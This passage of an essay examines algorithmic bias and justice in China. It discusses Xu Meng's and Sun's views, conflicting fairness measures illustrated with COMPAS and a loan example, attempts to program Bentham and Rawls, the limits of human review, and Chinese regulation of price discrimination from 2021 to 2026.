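Xu Meng (2026), in *在伦理之前* ("Before Ethical Thoughts"), thinks critics reach for moral judgement too early. Xu identifies dependence on data, bias, and the black box that hides how a program reaches its results as three "innate technical defects" of machine learning. To predict anything, a program must give some facts more weight than others, which requires assumptions. Xu concludes that the technology cannot work without bias, so it is unreasonable to demand that engineers remove it, and ethics should deal with the consequences instead.

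Xu and Sun both say that algorithms are never neutral, but they mean different things. Sun argues that an algorithm's values can make it unjust. Xu holds that most algorithmic bias is morally neutral, and follows Meng Lingyu on where discrimination begins.

The argument depends on two meanings of "bias". Every exam has to ask some questions and leave out others, so in Xu's broad sense every exam is biased, but an exam doesn't have to include questions that favour wealthy students, such as questions about yachts. The same distinction applies to Xu's own example of an insurer that predicts risk from driving experience, sex and past claims. The insurer needs some facts about its customers, but it could leave out sex and accept a less accurate prediction. Whether it should is a moral question about the design, and it arises before anyone acts on the prediction.

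Xu also counts commercial secrecy among the morally neutral causes of the black box. This is hard to accept, because a platform that refuses to reveal its pricing rule does so by choice, whereas a complex model may be impossible to explain even for people who try.

The word "bias" may not be as neutral as Xu needs. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophy paper, argues that in policy and activism, calling an algorithm biased already makes a moral demand, such as to correct it or compensate its victims. The paper also opposes imposing egalitarian accounts of bias on people who may not share them. This is a difficulty for Sun too, because Sun's case against discrimination assumes that everyone counts equally as a value subject.

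Xu is more convincing on what engineers can promise. A self-driving system trained only on motorways will perform badly in a city, however good its makers' intentions. Xu therefore favours "envelopment", the philosopher Scott Robbins's idea of restricting where a system operates and what it may produce. But a company that knows about the defect and sends the car into the city anyway is at fault, and so is one that sells the face-recognition program to police in a district where the minority lives.

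## 2024 to 2026: standards of justice and proposals for regulation

In the 2024 paper, Sun calls on society to establish the standing of all people as value subjects, "embed" the values of justice in algorithms, and create "dynamic evaluation and supervision mechanisms".

### The three demands in practice

The hotel platform that overcharges loyal guests can illustrate one way to divide this work among designers, firms and the state, though Sun's abstract does not make this division. If guests are value subjects, their needs help determine whether the pricing program is good, so its designers must consider more than revenue. The firm must let guests complain to someone who can change a price. The state must make this a legal right, because the firm could otherwise withdraw it at any time.

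Designers start embedding justice earlier, when they choose the program's goal. They might forbid the program to use a guest's loyalty in setting a price. The firm would then lose the extra 80 yuan it earned from that guest, and might lose business to competitors that still used loyalty to set prices. The state would therefore have to impose the same limit on all firms.

Supervision has to be "dynamic" because a program that keeps learning may treat guests equally in January but by June charge more to people who book after midnight, based on data showing that they will pay it. A single test before launch would miss this, so the firm would have to repeat the test and show inspectors the results.

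Sun proposes more specific measures in a 2022 paper on consumption. Sun argues that firms should open up their "black box" algorithms and protect consumers' right to informed consent. Reviewers should check the ethics of algorithms during development, and the authorities should hold people responsible for malicious ones. Sun hopes this review will turn an algorithm into a 良芯 ("good chip"), a pun on the Chinese word for conscience.

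Clearer terms would not cure the forced consent that Sun describes, because consent means little unless people can refuse and still book the room.

Liability for "malicious" algorithms is also too narrow. A firm whose face-recognition program works poorly for a minority because the training data included too few photographs of them has not acted maliciously. Gu and Guo describe a debate between fault-based liability, which they associate with American scholars, and strict liability, which they associate with Europe. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm however careful it was. This would help victims most, since they would not have to prove what went wrong inside a program they cannot inspect, but it could discourage firms from offering useful software.

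### Using people and ignoring them

In 2022 Sun complained that capital "degrades" consumers into tools for making profit and treats them merely as material for its own growth. In 2024 Sun asked for everyone to have the standing of a value subject. Together these passages suggest that a system is unjust when it serves some people's needs by treating others only as means. This standard is an inference from Sun's language of tools and value subjects.

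The word "only" matters because hotels and guests always use each other, the hotel to make money and the guest to get a bed. An openly announced student discount easily passes the test. A hidden surcharge for loyal guests is harder to defend because it works only if they don't know about it.

But this standard does not cover people whom a system leaves out. The company with the face-recognition program does not use the minority as a means to anything, and platforms earn almost nothing from the digital poor. To cover these people, the standard must also require a system to account for the needs of those who bring it no profit. Sun's criticism of technology that abandons "useless" places and people supports this addition, although Sun does not state it as a rule.

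Even the fuller standard does not specify how much each need should count. An ambulance service that cares equally about everyone must still decide whether to station its only spare vehicle in a city, where it will reach more patients, or near a village two hours from the nearest hospital.

### When two kinds of fairness conflict

An engineer who wants to embed a standard has to turn it into something a computer can measure. Suppose, in an example that is not Sun's, that a bank rejects loan applicants whom its program flags as likely to default. In each of two groups, the program flags 80% of the applicants who would default, and 80% of its flags are correct.

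| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters the program flags | 40 | 16 |
| Repayers the program flags | 10 | 4 |
| False-alarm rate (flagged repayers ÷ all repayers) | 20% | 5% |

The flags sound fair because they are equally reliable in both groups, but they also sound unfair because an applicant who would have repaid is four times as likely to be denied a loan in group A as in group B.

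Better programming cannot remove the conflict unless it removes the errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of defaulters the program catches, times the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, times the ratio of defaulters to repayers. For group A that is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1, or 20%, and for group B it is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 5%. Because the first two numbers are the same for both groups, the false-alarm rates of a program that catches any defaulters can match only if the groups default at the same rate or the program never flags a repayer.

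The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this debate to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that, except in unusual cases, no program can be fair in both ways.

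The bank could equalise the false-alarm rates by rejecting more people in group B. To reach 20%, it would have to turn away 16 repayers instead of four, so 12 more people would lose a loan they could have repaid and nobody in group A would gain. A rule that required only equal rates would allow this.

Value philosophy is of some help here because it focuses on how an error affects the person involved. A false alarm may deprive someone of a home if a flag leads to a rejected loan, but it wastes only an hour if the flag leads to free budgeting advice, where missing a case is worse. The two uses may therefore need different measures of fairness. But the theory gives no method for weighing the interests of a rejected borrower against those of the savers whose money the bank lends.

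Some scholars doubt that the conflict is so serious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Hedden thinks fairness requires only that a score mean the same thing for each group, in which case the gap in false alarms is not itself unfair. Green and Hu object that a clash between statistics does not prove that fairness is impossible. Their point fits Sun's wider theory. If half of group A would default because of low wages, higher wages would narrow the gap between the groups and so reduce the conflict, but no change to the software would address the low wages.

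Gu and Guo list three ways engineers can change the software: removing sensitive information from the data, adding constraints while the program learns, and adjusting its results afterwards. Removing information is the least promising, since COMPAS does not use race. Mao and Guo instead recommend that algorithms take protected characteristics into account and sometimes give disadvantaged groups special treatment. The bank might then accept somewhat riskier applicants from group A. A group B applicant rejected at the same level of risk could reasonably call that discrimination, so someone would have to defend the choice on moral grounds.

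### Bentham and Rawls as computer programs

Xu Yingjin (2022), a philosopher at Fudan University, doubts that any moral theory could be used to automate such choices. In *边沁、罗尔斯与分配正义的算法化研究*, a paper on turning distributive justice into algorithms, Xu tests several theories on a driverless tram that cannot stop in time and must hit either one person on its own track or five on another.

Jeremy Bentham judged actions by the total happiness they produce. A program that follows Bentham cannot always save five people over one, because the one might be a scientist whose work would benefit millions. It also cannot calculate such benefits. Xu suggests that if Einstein had died in childhood, humanity might have missed out on nuclear energy or escaped nuclear weapons. The program could instead measure how happy each outcome would make the public today. But if the five were enemy citizens in wartime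 and the public was fiercely nationalist, the program might have the tram kill all five to save one.

John Rawls asked which rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Xu imagines a platoon commander who follows Rawls by drawing lots for a deadly mission, excusing the wounded and including the commander's own name. But the people tied to the tracks cannot take part in a lottery, and whoever controls the tram runs no risk. Xu also argues that people need information to take part in a fair procedure, and that information is scarce too. Sharing it fairly would require another procedure, which would also need information, and so on.

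Rawls also accepts inequality if it benefits the worst off. Xu replies that a program would need information on how much extra pay each talented person requires to work harder, and that getting this information would mean lifting the veil of ignorance.

These objections are stronger against Bentham than against Rawls. Rawls wrote about a society's basic institutions, not emergencies, and the choice behind the veil is a thought experiment that doesn't require an actual meeting. An economist can also estimate which of three tax plans would leave the poorest people best off without knowing what motivates every surgeon, though the estimate may be wrong, as a finance minister's may be.

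Xu thinks a theory based on virtue would be the easiest to program, because a state could score people on their past conduct. But in *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean is a wanted man and Inspector Javert has an excellent record. A tram that compared scores might kill five people like Valjean to save Javert, which would repeat the courts' injustice.

Xu rejects only complete automation and accepts computers as aids. Sun's demand can still be met, because embedding justice does not require programming a whole theory of it. A rule such as "never use age to set a price" embeds a small part of justice and is easy to program, though someone still has to choose the rule.

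### What human supervisors can add

Human supervision is a better response to Xu's argument than to the arithmetic. A loan officer can hear that an applicant's last default followed a hospital bill, and consider facts that no designer foresaw. But the formula for false alarms applies to human errors too, so a loan officer exactly as reliable as the program would also reject more repayers from group A.

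People can decide which unfairness to accept and explain that decision to those it disadvantages. They can also change what happens to flagged applicants, for instance by asking them for more documents instead of rejecting them.

This takes time and skill. Gu and Guo point out that few officials understand both AI and public administration, and that expert supervisors have hidden biases. They warn that supervision can then create a false sense of security. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably approve most of the program's suggestions. Meeting Sun's third demand therefore requires reviewers with the time to read a file and the power to overrule the program. It also requires a record of how often they overrule it, because a reviewer who never does may be approving its suggestions without checking them.

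### What Chinese law already requires

Chinese law contains versions of many of these proposals. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires firms to make automated decisions transparent and their results fair, and forbids unreasonable differences in price. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that greatly affects them, and can refuse the decision if software alone made it. Firms that use algorithms for marketing must offer an option that does not target personal characteristics, according to a Chinese legal commentary that CSIS published in translation.

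The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms are more detailed. They cover software that recommends, ranks or filters information for users, and software that dispatches work.

| Sun's proposal | Closest counterpart in the 2022 rules |
|---|---|
| Standing for everyone | Services suited to older people (Article 19), protection of workers' pay and rest (20), a channel for complaints (22) |
| Embedded justice | A ban on unreasonable differences in price (21), a general principle of fairness (4) |
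| Continuous evaluation | Regular checks of models, data and results by the firm (8), inspections by the state (28) |
| Open algorithms | Publication of an algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings (16) |
| Informed consent | Notice to users (16), an option without personal targeting or a way to switch recommendations off (17) |
| Ethics review | A review system inside each firm (7) |
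| Liability | Warnings, orders to correct, and fines (31) |

The right to switch off recommendations partly addresses Sun's complaint about forced consent, since users can refuse personal targeting and keep using the app. It does not stop the platform from collecting their data. Platforms must also publish the main workings of their algorithms, but this does not show a hotel guest what other guests paid.

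The 2022 rules set weak penalties. A firm that fails to conduct an ethics review or disclose how an algorithm works can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but only if it refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious. A platform that gained 80 yuan from each booking by a loyal guest would recover the maximum fine after 1,250 bookings. Other laws may set heavier penalties for these faults, and the rules leave penalties for unfair pricing itself to such laws.

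The counterpart to embedded justice is the least complete. According to the CSIS commentary, a draft of the 2022 rules banned "discriminatory or biased user labels", but the final version dropped the ban. The commentary defends the change on the grounds that the wording was too broad and vague. *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现*, a legal paper on types of algorithmic fairness, finds China's norms poorly organised and hard to apply. It proposes lists of protected characteristics that lawmakers could update, and a consistent test for discrimination. Such a list would provide much of the protection that the dropped ban would have given.

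The values that Article 6 requires firms to embed are "mainstream" values and "positive energy". In 2022, Sun also wanted to combine mainstream values with digital technology. Promoting mainstream values is hard to reconcile with the demand to treat everyone as a value subject, because a minority may not share them. It also has little to do with fair treatment, since a platform could promote every approved message and still overcharge its loyal customers.

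Enforcement became more active in late 2024. Cai Ming's guide for the law firm Guantao describes a notice in which four departments targeted personalised price discrimination, manipulated rankings and harm to platform workers, among other problems. Firms had to inspect themselves and correct any problems by the end of December, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*. Officials were to verify the results in January and finish an assessment by 14 February 2025. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024) reports that the authorities also told platforms to correct algorithms that might exploit riders. A campaign can force quick changes, but it cannot catch problems that algorithms develop after it ends.

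Two sets of rules from 2026 are meant to last longer. Measures on the rules of online trading platforms took effect on 1 February. Xin's *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination* reports that they forbid platforms to charge different prices for the same goods or services under similar conditions. Rules on platform pricing followed on 10 April, and China Policy's *Beijing releases new rules to regulate internet platform pricing behaviour* says they will run for five years. They contain a similar ban, which applies under "identical conditions".

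Much depends on what counts as a condition. A platform could charge every hotel guest 480 yuan and send an 80-yuan coupon to those who compare prices. The loyal guest would pay as much as before, and the platform could call the difference a promotion. The April rules may help because they also push platforms to publish their rules for dynamic and differential pricing, as Wang Nan reports in *三部门联合出台新规，剑指大数据杀熟、自动续费陷阱*. If the platform disclosed that it sends coupons to people who compare prices, the loyal guest would at least know to compare them.

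None of this shows that Sun influenced the law. The 2021 law and the 2022 rules came before the 2024 paper, and ministers signed the 2022 rules on 31 December 2021, just before Sun's paper on consumption appeared. No known evidence connects Sun with the 2026 rules either. Complaints about personalised prices were already common in China and could have independently led Sun and the regulators to similar ideas.

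### Why state supervision is not enough

Much of this supervision relies on firms to check themselves. The 2022 rules make firms responsible for their own ethics reviews, and China Daily reports that large platforms will have to inspect their own pricing under the April rules. Gu and Guo think the state would know too little even if it sent more inspectors, because firms understand their systems better than officials do and protect them as trade secrets. Law also changes more slowly than software, and governments hesitate to act for fear of holding AI back.

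Gu and Guo do not trust the alternatives either. Firms have some reason to correct bias, because it damages their reputation, but they give up ethical commitments first when competition becomes fierce. The principles that professional associations publish are not binding, and large companies from rich countries have too much influence in these associations. Gu and Guo therefore propose "meta-governance", in which the state coordinates firms, associations and the public.

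Coordination alone does not give a firm a reason to forgo profit. A hotel platform that stopped overcharging loyal guests would lose money, and its reputation would improve only if customers could tell it apart from its rivals. The plan is more convincing if the state first forces platforms to disclose their pricing rules and open their systems to outside tests. Consumer councils, journalists and academics could then do much of the checking. The Guangzhou reporter who compared prices on two phones, for example, could have settled the matter quickly with access to the platform's records.

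Outside checks would be even more important under the public ownership that Sun proposed in 2022. A state that owned the platforms and their data would be supervising itself, and could be as reluctant as any company to publish its mistakes. Sun's abstract calls for supervision but does not say who should carry it out. To protect people as value subjects, at least some supervisors would have to be independent of whoever owns the system, including the state.
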